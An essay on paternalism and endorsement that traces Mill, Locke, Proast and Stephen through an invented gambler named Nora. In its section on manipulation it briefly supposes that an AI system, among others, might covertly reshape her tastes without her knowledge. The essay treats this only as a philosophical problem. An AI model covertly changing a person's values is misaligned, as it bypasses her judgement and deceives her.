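# Liberal objections to coercing people for their own good, from Mill to the manipulation of values by AI

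## What paternalism, indirect coercion and endorsement mean

Paternalism means interfering with a person, against their will, for their own good. Governments practise it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or workers pay into a pension, and doctors practise it when they keep a diagnosis from a patient who would want to know. Liberals have distrusted it at least since 1859, when John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to protect other people. Mill thought the person's own good was a good reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him", but never for compelling him (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*).

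Some liberals add that such compulsion cannot succeed, because a life does not improve when someone fills it with activities that the person living it does not value. Their critics answer that force can work indirectly. People may come to value what the law first made them do. The state can also remove a bad option without pushing anyone into a good one, or change what the options cost. Much of the disagreement is therefore about endorsement, a person's own positive judgement that an activity or way of life is worth living by. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked the central question, which is whether endorsement adds to the value a good already has for someone (the additive view) or whether the good has no value for that person without it (the constitutive view).

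An invented case helps to distinguish the positions. Nora spends most of her evenings at gambling machines. She knows the odds, can afford her losses, neglects nobody and could stop if she chose to. Other people think that singing in a choir would give her a better life. Suppose they are right, but Nora has heard their reasons and is not interested. They could use the power of the state to compel her to attend the choir, ban the machines, or tax the machines and subsidise the choir. They could also change what she wants without her noticing.

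### Paternalism and coercion

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald) defines paternalism by three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. The act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy (roughly, the capacity to run one's own life), the person has not consented to it, and the actor does it only because he believes it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

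Each of these conditions is hard to apply in some cases. If a wife hides her sleeping pills so that her suicidal husband cannot take them, it is not obvious that she has limited his liberty. Motives are also often mixed. A ban on drunk driving protects both the drunk driver and everyone else on the road. Grill (2012) explains in *Paternalism* that this is why some philosophers call the reasons for a law paternalistic, rather than the law itself. The consent condition matters most for Nora. Someone who does not know what another person is doing to her has not consented, but she has not refused either. Changing Nora's wants without her knowledge therefore counts as paternalism only if "against their will" is read a little loosely, to include acting without her consent.

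Hard paternalism overrides a voluntary choice, while soft paternalism, in the sense used here, checks whether the choice is voluntary. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander cannot warn him because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold the man back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him cross if he knows and still wants to, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to keep holding him. (Usage varies. Grill defines "soft" paternalism mainly as any benevolent interference with people whose choices are already known to be insufficiently voluntary, and mentions the checking sense second.) A soft paternalist could stop Nora at the door of the arcade to ask whether she understands the odds and whether an addiction is driving her choice. In the example, she understands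 the odds and is not driven by addiction, so anyone who still wants to interfere is a hard paternalist.

They are also questioning her ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a rider who prefers safety to convenience but neglects the means to it with one who really prefers the wind in his hair. Correcting the first rider requires only what Gerald Dworkin calls weak paternalism, while correcting the second requires strong paternalism, because it treats his values as mistaken. Nora resembles the second rider, since she has made no error about how to get what she wants.

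Coercion means getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes the physical kind, in which one person pushes or locks up another, from the volitional kind, in which a robber says "your money or your life" and the victim hands over the money himself. Threatening someone means proposing to make them worse off if they don't comply, while making an offer means proposing to make them better off if they do. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline for comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped most later work, imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and now proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Taxes and subsidies raise a milder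 version of the problem, because someone has to decide which price is normal.

The phrase "no acceptable alternative" also needs a standard. Kiener reports that, for the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, a threat coerces when it would leave the person unacceptably worse off, measured against an objective list of needs. By that test, threatening Nora with prison for missing choir practice would coerce her, but threatening her with a fine of a few pounds probably would not. The test doesn't settle whether the coercion is wrong. A police officer who threatens to shoot a gunman unless he drops his weapon coerces him and may be right to do so. Other theorists, however, reserve the word "coercion" for illegitimate pressure. Mill stretched the word to include the pressure of public opinion.

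### What makes a life go well

Paternalists claim to make people's lives better, so they need an account of what makes a life better. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives hedonist, desire and objective-list theories as the three standard families. Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, adds a fourth that combines elements of the others.

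Hedonists hold that pleasure, or happiness, and the absence of pain are all that ultimately matter. On this view, friendship is good for someone to the extent that she enjoys it. A hedonist would compare Nora's two possible lives by adding up how each feels from day to day, counting the boredom and resentment of the first compulsory rehearsals against the choir. The life with the choir could still come out better, so hedonism doesn't rule out in advance that forcing someone could be good for her.

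On desire theories, a thing is good for a person because she wants it, so friendship benefits those who want friends for their own sake. Choir practice then does nothing directly for Nora as she is now, but a paternalist could appeal to her future desires. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on what would best fulfil someone's desires "throughout his life". If Nora would spend thirty years wanting to sing once she had begun, those later desires seem to count too. Desire theories have more trouble with worthless wants. Someone who longs to stare at the ceiling all day, or to drink a glass of poison, hardly seems to benefit from getting his wish.

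Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, benefit people whatever they feel about them. Intropi gives the example of a misanthrope who has no friends and does not regret it, but whose life still goes less well. This account is the most useful one for paternalists because, if making music is on the list, Nora benefits from singing even while she watches the clock. The usual worry is alienation, since it is hard to see how a masterpiece makes an artist's life better if she disowns it and thinks it worthless.

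Hybrid theorists hold that something improves a person's life only if it is a real good and the person has a positive attitude towards it. A swim in the lake improves a life only if swimming is in fact good for the swimmer and the swimmer endorses it. The glass of poison doesn't qualify because it isn't a real good, and the disowned masterpiece doesn't because it isn't endorsed. If gambling has no worth, Nora's evenings at the machines add nothing to her well-being, however much she approves of them. Evenings in a choir that she despises add nothing either. Forcing her to sing could help only if she came to endorse it, or if the singing led to some other good that she does endorse.

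Endorsing an activity is different from wanting or enjoying it. Nora might crave the machines, enjoy every minute and still judge that she was wasting her evenings. How much endorsement requires is less clear. Intropi, drawing on Joseph Raz, treats it as whole-hearted engagement. Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), describes a weaker reading on which a person need only not be alienated from the activity. He imagines citizens with no opinion about art who visit museums because the government gives them a tax break for going. They do not affirm the value of these visits, but on the weaker reading they may benefit from them.

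The difference matters because of the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing makes a person's life better unless that person endorses it. The constraint is most persuasive for religious worship, which seems to do little for someone who sees no point in it. The stronger the attitude required for endorsement, the less a paternalist can achieve. The origin of the attitude may matter too. If somebody drugged Nora into loving the choir, her approval would be sincere, but many people would still hesitate to count it. Endorsement is genuine if it is formed in a way that lets it count towards the value of a life, though which ways qualify is disputed.

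### Perfectionism and state neutrality

Political perfectionism is the claim that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that the state may promote them. Perfectionists in the tradition of Aristotle derive the better ways from an account of human nature, while others simply list the goods. Neither group has to believe in a single best life. A perfectionist can consider singing in a choir better than playing gambling machines without ranking the choir above or below a chess club. Perfectionists also do not have to favour force, since a government can promote art by paying for it.

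Perfectionism and paternalism overlap, but neither requires the other. A state that forces drivers to wear seat belts when they themselves put safety first acts paternalistically, but it takes no stand on how they should live. Some perfectionists would fund great art for its own sake, whether or not it improved anybody's life. The plan to move Nora from the arcade to the choir for her own good is both perfectionist and paternalistic, so it faces the objections to both.

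State neutrality is the view that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over another. Many of its defenders accept, at least for the sake of argument, that some lives are better than others, and deny only that the state may act on this. They disagree about what neutrality forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version that allows the state to promote the good only with the consent of those under its authority, and another that requires only a consensus in society. Wall objects that the consensus version would let a state promote a religion if it was popular enough, and such a state does not look neutral.

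A third version forbids the state to justify its actions by appeal to ideas of the good about which reasonable people disagree. Under this rule a government could tax gambling machines to raise revenue, or because arcades attract crime, but not because singing is a better way to spend an evening than gambling. Some neutralists find this too lax, since officials could promote one religion and defend the policy as a means to civil peace. They would also forbid the state to pursue neutral ends by favouring one way of life over others.

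### Four ways to change Nora's evenings

Indirect coercion is the use of state force to create conditions in which people's lives may improve. It is indirect because the force does not itself supply the good. The state may remove bad options, change costs through taxes and tax-funded subsidies, or compel conduct in the hope that people will later endorse it.

Compelling Nora to attend the choir is the crudest of these. The law can make her attend rehearsals and probably make her sing, but it cannot order her to find singing worthwhile. Supporters of compulsion are relying on her coming to find it so. Does singing do her any good before then? And if she does come round, does her approval justify the compulsion, given that the compulsion helped produce it?

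A ban on the machines leaves Nora free to join the choir, take up chess or stay at home, and she can choose any of these because she values it. The law may threaten only the arcade's owner with punishment, as a ban on making cigarettes threatens only manufacturers. Gerald Dworkin still counts such measures as paternalism, because they are meant to protect customers who accepted the risk. He calls this paternalism impure because the law interferes with more people than it protects. The endorsement constraint seems to apply less strongly here, since the state is not steering Nora into anything she rejects. It remains uncertain whether a life is worse when others have removed the bad options in advance.

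Taxing the machines and subsidising the choir changes their prices but leaves every option open. This is the most familiar of the three routes. In *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, Sládeček gives the regulation and taxation of gambling as an example of how states already influence what people do. But the policy may work on Nora like a bribe instead of treating her as someone who can judge the two activities on their merits. Grill sees no clear line between imposing costs and outright prevention, and a high enough tax would close the arcade as surely as a ban. Taxpayers who care for neither singing nor gambling also have to pay for the choir.

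Some writers use the phrase "indirect coercion" only for this last kind of policy. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, contrasts two ways of promoting art. In one, the state threatens to imprison John unless he attends a three-year art course. In the other, it spends a small part of his taxes on museums he never has to visit. Both policies involve coercion, because John also goes to prison if he refuses to pay the tax, but Mang calls only the museum policy indirectly coercive. In his terms, compelling Nora to sing or forbidding her to gamble would be direct coercion. Other philosophers call subsidies non-coercive without mentioning the taxes that pay for them.

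The remaining method is manipulation, which uses no force or threats but influences someone by bypassing or subverting their judgement, though accounts differ over what that covers. Suppose somebody shapes what Nora sees and hears each day until her tastes shift from the machines to the choir, without her ever learning why. This goes further than a nudge, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because standard nudges are supposed to help people towards ends they already have, while this changes the ends themselves. An advertiser, a friend or an AI system might attempt it, as well as a state. Nora would now sing gladly and say, sincerely, that her evenings are better than they used to be. Objecting only to force doesn't settle whether that endorsement counts or, if it does, whether anyone has wronged her.

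## Locke, Proast and Mill on what force can do for a person, 1689 to 1859

Christians debated whether the state could save people's souls by force long before liberals debated whether it could force people to live better. Most Protestants in early modern Europe agreed with Catholics that a ruler should support the true religion and suppress false ones. Mark Goldie explains in his introduction to Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010) that preachers followed St Augustine, who read Christ's words "compel them to come in" as permission to coerce people who strayed from the church. The English philosopher John Locke attacked this view in *A Letter Concerning Toleration*. He wrote it in Holland in 1685, just after Louis XIV ended the toleration of Protestants in France, and it appeared in 1689.

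### Locke on force and belief

Two of Locke's arguments are easy to confuse. The first is that force cannot change an opinion, because only "light and evidence" can. A ruler has only outward penalties, such as fines and prison, and these give nobody a reason to think a doctrine true. The second is that a man who attends a church he thinks false gets no nearer to salvation and adds hypocrisy to his other sins. If both arguments are right, the state can make people attend church but cannot save them by doing so.

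Locke calls the argument about worth the principal consideration, but he applies it only to religion. "I may grow rich by an art that I take not delight in", he writes, and he adds that a remedy may cure a person who has no faith in it, but a religion cannot save a person who distrusts it. In modern terms, Locke takes the constitutive view of worship but not of money or health.

Locke therefore needs a different reason to stop a prince from forcing his subjects to be healthy, which he finds in the purpose of government. He argues that laws protect people's health and property against the fraud and violence of others, but not against their own neglect. He mocks the idea of a law that would make everyone consult Roman physicians, or become merchants or musicians to get rich. The Fraser Institute's *Toleration* (2022) interprets him as rejecting outright the punishment of self-harming conduct.

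Locke gives two further arguments that would hold even if penalties could change minds. First, rulers have no authority over souls. God never gave it to them, and their subjects could not, because nobody can agree in advance to believe whatever someone else tells him. Second, princes hold many different religions and each thinks his own is orthodox, so if all of them were allowed to enforce what they took to be the truth, most would enforce error.

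### Proast on indirect force

Jonas Proast was an Oxford clergyman who resented the new legal toleration of dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England. He answered Locke in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d* (1690). He agrees with Locke that only reasons and arguments can convince anyone, and that a religion cannot save a person who does not believe in it, but he denies that force is therefore useless.

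Proast argues that most people take their religion from their upbringing, from people they admire or from worldly advantage. They then grow fond of it because it is theirs, as parents dote on their children, and study only their own side of the controversy. Advice and entreaty have no effect on someone in this state. A moderate penalty might, by making it uncomfortable to go on without thinking. The person then asks whether his religion is worth the trouble and listens to arguments he had refused to hear. If he changes his mind, the arguments have convinced him, and the penalty has helped only "indirectly and at a distance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* attributes to Proast another way force can help, by keeping people from hearing or reading things that would lead them astray.

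Proast thinks a belief that begins with a penalty can still be worth something. He argues that a true religion is no less true if force drove a man to examine it, and no less acceptable to God, who himself drives people to obedience by afflicting them.

Proast rejects burning, maiming and starvation in prison, partly because such cruelty makes both victims and spectators hate the religion that practises it. He would allow only as much force as ordinarily makes people "of common discretion" weigh the question carefully, and he declines to say how much that is. He replies to the worry about mistaken rulers that the power exists to bring people to the true religion, whatever the ruler believes. If a ruler misuses it, Proast argues, his subjects will suffer some tolerable inconvenience, but they will examine the controversy, see that he is wrong and understand the truth better than before.

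### Locke's answers

Locke replied within months in *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690), writing as if he were a third person defending the author of the first. He concedes the psychological point ("I grant it: Make your best of it") but denies that usefulness gives a ruler any right to use force. He argues that a sword thrust may save a man's life by opening a hidden abscess, and castration might make lustful men chaste, but these benefits would not make either act lawful. If usefulness were enough to make force lawful, private citizens could lawfully penalise one another too.

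Locke also thinks the penalties would fall on the wrong people. Proast wants to correct people's failure to think, but the law would punish dissenters, including some who have thought hard, and spare the many conformists who never have. People who care little about religion tend to join whichever church offers protection and promotion. Locke compares the plan to punishing everyone who stammers in order to stop swearing. He adds that no official asks a dissenter who conforms whether he has weighed the arguments, and complains that people take the sacrament to keep their posts or to get a licence to sell ale.

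It is also unclear when the penalties should stop. The authorities cannot see whether a man has considered the matter, only whether he has come to church, so in practice they would keep punishing him until he agreed with them. Proast admits that anyone who defies small penalties must eventually face the sword.

Finally, indirect force can lead people to falsehood as easily as to truth. Rulers can use it to make English dissenters listen to Anglican clergy or French Protestants listen to Catholic priests. Locke guesses that fewer than one ruler in ten follows the true religion, and concludes that such force would do at least ten times as much harm as good. Careful thought does not protect people from error either. Locke recalls two scholarly brothers called Reynolds, one Protestant and one Catholic, who exchanged papers on their differences until each had converted the other.

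These answers differ in strength. The complaint about the wrong people defeats the policy Proast had in mind, but a government could meet much of it by making everyone, including conformists, attend the same debate. The argument from error depends on how badly rulers judge the subject. Few people would trust them on theology, but many would trust them on which bridges are unsafe. The objection about authority is the only one that applies however well the policy works, but it depends on Locke's whole theory of what governments are for. Proast thought this theory begged the question, because he believed governments exist to provide every benefit they can. Neither man persuaded the other. Locke published a third letter in 1692, and an unfinished fourth came out after his death.

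### How much of the original argument survives

Jeremy Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, asks whether Locke's case could dissuade anyone from persecution today, and judges it "inadequate and unconvincing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Waldron takes Locke's main argument to be that persecution is irrational by the persecutor's own standards, because force acts on the will and nobody can change a belief at will. This part of the argument holds, since threatening a man with prison is a foolish way to make him believe in the Trinity. But the argument does not apply to a persecutor who wants something else, such as civil peace, and Waldron agrees with Proast that force can change beliefs indirectly.

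Some of Locke's defenders reply that Waldron has picked out the wrong argument. Stanton (2006), in *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration*, points out that Locke's opponents already accepted that persecution could not produce belief by itself. On this reading, Locke's main claim was that people don't need persecution, because their own faculties are good enough to discover what God wants of them. This was the centre of his quarrel with Proast, who thought that most people would never examine their religion unless somebody pushed them. According to *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective*, Locke's point was that persecution usually fails because it makes its victims hostile and distrustful. Proast had said the same of severe penalties, which leaves the factual question of whether mild ones do too.

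Other defenders raise the standard for what counts as success. The political philosopher Susan Mendus observes that a brainwashed person might sincerely recite a creed, yet we might still refuse to call it her genuine belief. Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, argues that Locke was concerned with sincerity, and that inquiry undertaken only under duress is bound to be insincere. This looks too strong, since some students who start reading for fear of an exam continue because the subject interests them. Richard Vernon argues more modestly that people want to hold the right beliefs for the right reasons, so they would not consent to a system in which superior force could determine which reasons prevail. Historians still disagree about which of these views was Locke's own. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, argues that Waldron and Bou-Habib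 both misread him.

### The same dispute about endorsement

The modern debate takes the same form, with "a better life" in place of salvation and "endorsement" in place of belief. A critic of the liberals can accept that the choir does Nora no good until she endorses it, and that a law can't make her endorse it by ordering her to. The critic can still favour compulsion, as Proast did, by arguing that once attendance has taught Nora to love singing, her endorsement is as good as anybody else's. Liberals can give much the same replies as Locke and his defenders. They can say that endorsement produced this way may not be genuine, that the state may have no authority over how Nora spends her evenings, or that officials may be wrong about choirs and their methods may put her off singing for life.

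The parallel is incomplete, however, because Locke thought that religion needs inward assent and that wealth and medicine do not. Anyone who applies his argument to the whole of life has to show that choirs, careers and friendships resemble worship more than they resemble medicine.

Proast wanted to use force only to make people listen to the arguments. Nora has already heard the case for the choir and is not interested, so his principle gives no reason to penalise her. An official who kept fining her would have to treat her refusal as proof that she had not really considered the case, as Locke expected officials to end up doing under Proast's scheme. Critics who expect singing to change her mind are relying on practice rather than argument, and Proast does not defend that.

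### Mill's principle and its exclusions

Locke did not extend his argument to ways of living in general. In the *Second Letter* he even recommends that magistrates use laws and penalties to force people to live good lives, because he thinks living well is the surest way to a right understanding of religion. This is hard to reconcile with the first *Letter*, where he says that the law does not punish covetousness and idleness because they violate nobody's rights. Goldie concludes that readers who want arguments for moral diversity must turn to *On Liberty*.

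Mill's "one very simple principle" in *On Liberty* is that the law and public opinion may compel adults only to prevent harm to others, and not for their own good, "either physical or moral". The state may still make people give evidence in court or share in the common defence, since Mill thinks that a person can harm others by doing nothing.

Mill excludes children from his objection to paternalism, along with anyone else who still needs other people's care. More notoriously, he excludes whole societies that he calls "backward", for which he considers despotism legitimate if it aims at their improvement and achieves it. This was a practical question for Mill, who had spent most of his working life at the East India Company. In each case he asks whether people can improve through free and equal discussion, and where they cannot, he accepts coercion for their own good.

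Mill also declines to argue from abstract right. He says utility is the final test, provided it includes "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". A right could forbid compulsion even where compulsion worked, but because Mill argues from utility, he has to show that compulsion makes things worse. If his principle is to be absolute, he has to show this for every case or explain why society should behave as if it were true of every case.

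### Who knows and cares most about a life

Mill argues that each person has the greatest interest in their own well-being. Apart from close friends and family, other people care about it only slightly, and society hardly at all. Even the most ordinary man or woman also knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than any outsider could. Society has to act on general presumptions, which may be false. Even when they are true, officials may misapply them to individual cases.

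The argument assumes that what matters is knowing one's own feelings and circumstances. That is plausible for choosing a job or a spouse, but less so for choosing a drug, where a pharmacist may know more than the customer about what will happen to the customer. Nora's knowledge is also limited. She knows best what an evening at the machines is like for her, but she has never sung in a choir, so she is guessing what that would be like, just as the officials are.

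Mill had seen this difficulty earlier, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He wrote that consumers are usually good judges of what they buy, but that people without education are poor judges of its value, and that those who need it most tend to want it least. He used this to justify public provision of education.

The argument therefore supports a presumption against interference. Whoever wants to interfere has the burden of proof, and in most cases will not be able to meet it. But the presumption does not hold where an outsider plainly knows better and cares. Mill adds that the mistakes people make by ignoring good advice matter far less than the evil of letting others constrain them for their own good. This is a claim about the total effect of allowing such constraint, so it could be true even though some individual interventions would do good.

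### Why the public interferes in the wrong place

Mill's strongest argument, by his own account, is that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly. He thinks a majority is fairly reliable on questions of duty to others, because it only has to judge its own interests. But its opinion about how somebody else should live is at best a view about what is good for other people, and often mere distaste. Mill gives such distaste no weight against the person's own choice. The offence a bigot takes at someone's religion no more balances the believer's attachment to it than a thief's wish for a purse balances the owner's wish to keep it.

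Mill supports this with examples. A Muslim majority might ban pork, which it sincerely finds disgusting. The Spanish thought it impious to worship God in any way but the Catholic one. Puritans in power had suppressed music, dancing and the theatre. In Mill's day, campaigners wanted to ban alcohol in Britain, as several American states had done, and to stop people amusing themselves on Sundays. Mill thinks a Protestant who approves of one of these laws and resents the others is using "the logic of persecutors", who believe they may persecute others because they are right, but that others must not persecute them because those others are wrong.

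Mill's argument is Locke's argument about princes, with the majority in place of the prince. The resemblance is closest on Alex Tuckness's reading of Locke, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tuckness thinks Locke came to test a principle by asking what would happen if fallible rulers everywhere tried to follow it. The principle that rulers should promote the true religion by force fails this test because so many of them would promote a false one. Mill similarly rejects compelling people for their own good because so many majorities would compel people to share their tastes.

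An argument of this form can support something close to an absolute ban. If the public cannot tell good interventions from bad ones, a rule against all of them may do more good than judging each case. But the case for the ban is only as strong as the evidence that the public judges badly. Nearly all of Mill's examples concern religion, morals or respectability, where majorities have a poor record, and it is not obvious that a law about motorcycle helmets comes from the same bigotry. The argument is also about the public and its officials, so it applies much less to a sister who has known Nora for forty years and is right about her.

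### Individuality and experiments in living

Mill's chapter on individuality contains an argument that, unlike those two, might count against coercion even by a well-informed and benevolent government. He says people develop perception, judgement and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill admits that others might steer such a man into a good path and keep him out of harm's way, but asks what the man's "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

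Locke's argument, at least on Waldron's reading, works only if force fails to deliver the good it aims at. Mill allows that force may deliver a good, but says that the person still loses something. He calls acting from one's own character "one of the principal ingredients of human happiness", which makes it one ingredient among several. This puts him nearer the additive view than the constitutive one, although the match is loose because choosing a thing is different from endorsing it. Nora might endorse a choir she never chose to join, and many people choose things every day that they think worthless.

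Individuality also benefits other people. A way of life that suits one person will cramp another, and nobody can work out in advance which ways of living are good, so society needs what Mill calls "experiments of living". Failed experiments are useful too, because other people can see their consequences.

All this assumes that choosing strengthens the faculties, and that it does so often enough to make up for bad choices. The first assumption is doubtful for some activities. Playing a gambling machine takes very little judgement, and Nora might use her faculties more in learning an alto line under protest. Mill could reply that deciding how to spend her evenings is itself the exercise, and that a person of tolerable common sense does best to plan her own life, even if others could design a better one. But he could hardly claim that every restriction takes away much of her individuality, since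 a law about labels on bottles takes away almost none.

The argument therefore counts against compulsion even when the state is well informed. It is strongest against attempts to impose a whole way of life and weakest against small safety rules. By itself, it supports a presumption against compulsion but not a ban. Mill can best defend an absolute rule by adding his distrust of the public, and arguing that some interventions might do more good than harm but nobody can rely on governments to find them. From 1873 onwards, critics repeatedly questioned whether this was enough to justify an absolute rule.

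### Bridges, poisons and slavery

The last chapter of *On Liberty* applies the principle to particular cases. In Mill's own version of the bridge example, there is no time to warn a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. A passer-by may seize him without infringing his liberty, because Mill takes liberty to mean doing what one wants, and the man has no wish to end up in the water. Mill assumes here that the bridge is certain to give way. If it is merely risky, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, so others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

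Mill treats poisons similarly. The law may require a label saying that the bottle contains poison, since no buyer could wish not to know that. He opposes requiring every buyer to produce a doctor's certificate, because this would raise the price for everyone and prevent some people with a good use for the drug from getting it. He does allow the law to make sellers record the buyer's name and stated purpose, but the aim is to catch murderers. In Nora's case, the labelling rule would let the state print the odds on every machine, but she already knows them, and the rule would not justify doing anything more.

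Mill still lets people who think Nora is wasting her evenings tell her so, press unwanted advice on her, avoid her company and warn their friends against her example. Locke had likewise insisted that "it is one thing to persuade, another to command". Both would let a preacher press his arguments on a reluctant dissenter, but would not let a magistrate fine the dissenter to make him listen. Mill's distinction is hard to apply in practice because he also wants to protect people from the tyranny of opinion. In his view, Nora must put up with the natural consequences of other people's freedom to dislike her habits, but they may not set out to punish her.

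Mill is less sure about people who profit from the habit. He says society must tolerate gambling, but he questions whether it must also tolerate the keeper of a gambling-house, who has an interest in encouraging it. He sees considerable force in the case for closing such places to the public and leaving people free to gamble at home or in private clubs. But he also finds it odd to punish the keeper, an accessory, when the gambler must go free. He declines to decide, so *On Liberty* gives no clear answer on banning Nora's machines.

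Slavery contracts also test Mill's principle, because he says the law should void a competent adult's agreement to sell himself for life. He reasons that society normally leaves people's voluntary acts alone out of regard for their liberty, and that a voluntary choice is evidence that the chosen thing is at least bearable to the chooser. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, and Mill writes that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Nor is his staying with his master evidence that the life suits him, because he can't leave.

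Mill asks only that courts refuse to help the master, which is milder than punishing the man who sells himself. But this still overrides a voluntary choice, and Mill says that his reasons apply far more widely than to slavery. In the *Principles* he argues that permanent contracts in general deserve suspicion, because the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement holds when the judgement rests on present experience, but not when it is made beforehand and cannot be reversed after experience has gone against it. Paternalists can use this argument wherever a choice is irrevocable, but not against Nora's evenings, since she could stop tomorrow.

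### The tax on drink

Mill then asks whether a state that permits drinking may discourage it by making alcohol more expensive. He says that a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to get differs "only in degree" from prohibition, and is justified only if prohibition is. Suppose a glass of gin costs fourpence and a tax raises the price to sixpence. People who can afford only fourpence must go without, as they would under a ban. Those who can afford sixpence may go on drinking, but they pay a penalty of twopence a glass for their taste. Mill holds that once people have met their obligations to the state and to others, how they spend the rest of their money is their own business.

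Mill approves of a special tax on alcohol, though his argument so far would seem to rule one out. The state has to raise money, and in most countries it has to raise a large part of it by taxing goods. It therefore cannot avoid penalizing some purchases, and for some buyers the penalty will amount to a ban. Mill concludes that the state should tax the goods consumers can best spare, and above all those that do harm beyond a very moderate quantity. Alcohol meets both conditions, so he would tax it up to the point that brings in the most revenue, provided the state needs the money.

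The limit follows from the argument. As the tax rises, people buy less, and eventually they buy so much less that revenue falls. Any further increase loses money, so only deterrence could explain it.

Mill's position can look odd. If two governments imposed the same tax on alcohol at the same rate, one to raise revenue and the other to stop people drinking, he would approve of the first tax and condemn the second, although drinkers could not tell them apart. His defence has to be that the revenue must come from somewhere. If drinkers did not pay it, people who like tea or sugar would, and they would be penalised for their tastes instead. A tax meant only to deter drinking adds an unnecessary penalty.

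This still concedes something to the paternalist, because part of the reason for taxing gin rather than tea is that too much gin harms the drinker. Mill thus lets people's own good help decide where an unavoidable burden falls, though it can never justify creating one. The same reasoning would allow a tax on Nora's machines if the treasury needed the money, up to the rate that raised the most revenue, but not a tax that officials had set high enough to empty the arcade. Philosophers have disputed since the 1980s whether purposes can matter so much.

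Mill objects more strongly to limiting the number of pubs. He lets the state license them, control their hours and close the disorderly ones, since these measures protect the public. But cutting their number to reduce temptation inconveniences everyone because some people would drink too much, and he says this policy suits only a society that treats its labouring classes as children.

### Commands and offers of help

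Subsidies raise a different question, which Mill answers most fully in book V of the *Principles*. He distinguishes two kinds of government intervention. In authoritative intervention, the government controls what people do by forbidding something, requiring it or demanding a licence for it. In non-authoritative intervention, it gives advice and information, or sets up its own agency beside private ones and leaves people free to use either. A government can maintain an established church and still tolerate other churches, run schools without forbidding anyone else to teach, or run a post office without punishing people who send letters some other way.

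Mill says that authoritative intervention needs a much stronger justification than a government service that people may ignore, and that it has no place at all in large parts of life. Offering such a service infringes nobody's liberty, but *On Liberty* still recommends caution, because people may do the job better themselves, they learn by doing it, and every new task adds to the power of the state.

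By this test, a municipal choir that Nora may ignore is non-authoritative, as is a leaflet about the pleasures of singing. An order to attend and a ban on the machines are both authoritative. A deterrent tax falls in between because it leaves the machines available, but *On Liberty* calls it a penalty and groups it with prohibition. A subsidy for the choir might change the relative cost of Nora's two options as much as a tax on the machines would, but Mill would accept the subsidy far more readily because it does not penalize her for what she prefers.

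Mill notes in the *Principles* that nearly everything a government does has one compulsory element, the taxes that fund it. He adds that the restrictions that prevent people from evading those taxes increase the burden.

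## Mill's critics and the appeal to personal sovereignty, 1873 to 1986

Mill argued on utilitarian grounds for an absolute ban on compelling adults for their own good. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), James Fitzjames Stephen accepted utility as the standard but rejected the ban. Stephen was an English lawyer who had recently spent two and a half years helping to govern India. He had admired *On Liberty* when it came out, but his time in India, the extension of the vote in 1867 and Mill's later writings turned him against it. He remained a utilitarian of a kind; the Spectator's reviewer noted in June 1873 that, for Stephen, the only ultimate test of right was whether actions tend to produce happiness. Stephen and Mill therefore disagreed mainly about what compulsion does to people.

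### Stephen on the good that compulsion does

Stephen's main complaint is that Mill has no proof that most adults know their own interests so well, and are so inclined to pursue them, that nobody could ever promote those interests by compelling them. Gerald Dworkin quotes this objection in his essay *Paternalism* (1972). Stephen values liberty only for what it leads to, and compares it to a hole in a water pipe. Nobody can say how large the hole should be without knowing about water, pipes and what the water is for. Stephen thinks that people can likewise choose between liberty and compulsion only by comparing the advantages of each in particular cases.

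He also thinks that compulsion already does a great deal of good, mostly through fear of the neighbours' disapproval, which restrains far more people from far more acts than the criminal law does. Since Mill's principle covers public opinion as well as the law, Stephen concludes that applying it rigorously would destroy morality. This is unfair to Mill, who lets Nora's neighbours disapprove of her and avoid her company. But the two men also disagreed about what would happen if the pressure stopped. Mill thought people would develop their faculties, while Stephen thought most of them would drift into idleness.

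Stephen did not want officials to supervise private life. He compared regulating love and friendship by law to pulling an eyelash out of someone's eye with tongs. He might well have left Nora's evenings alone, but only because interference would be clumsy, not because she had any right to spend them as she liked.

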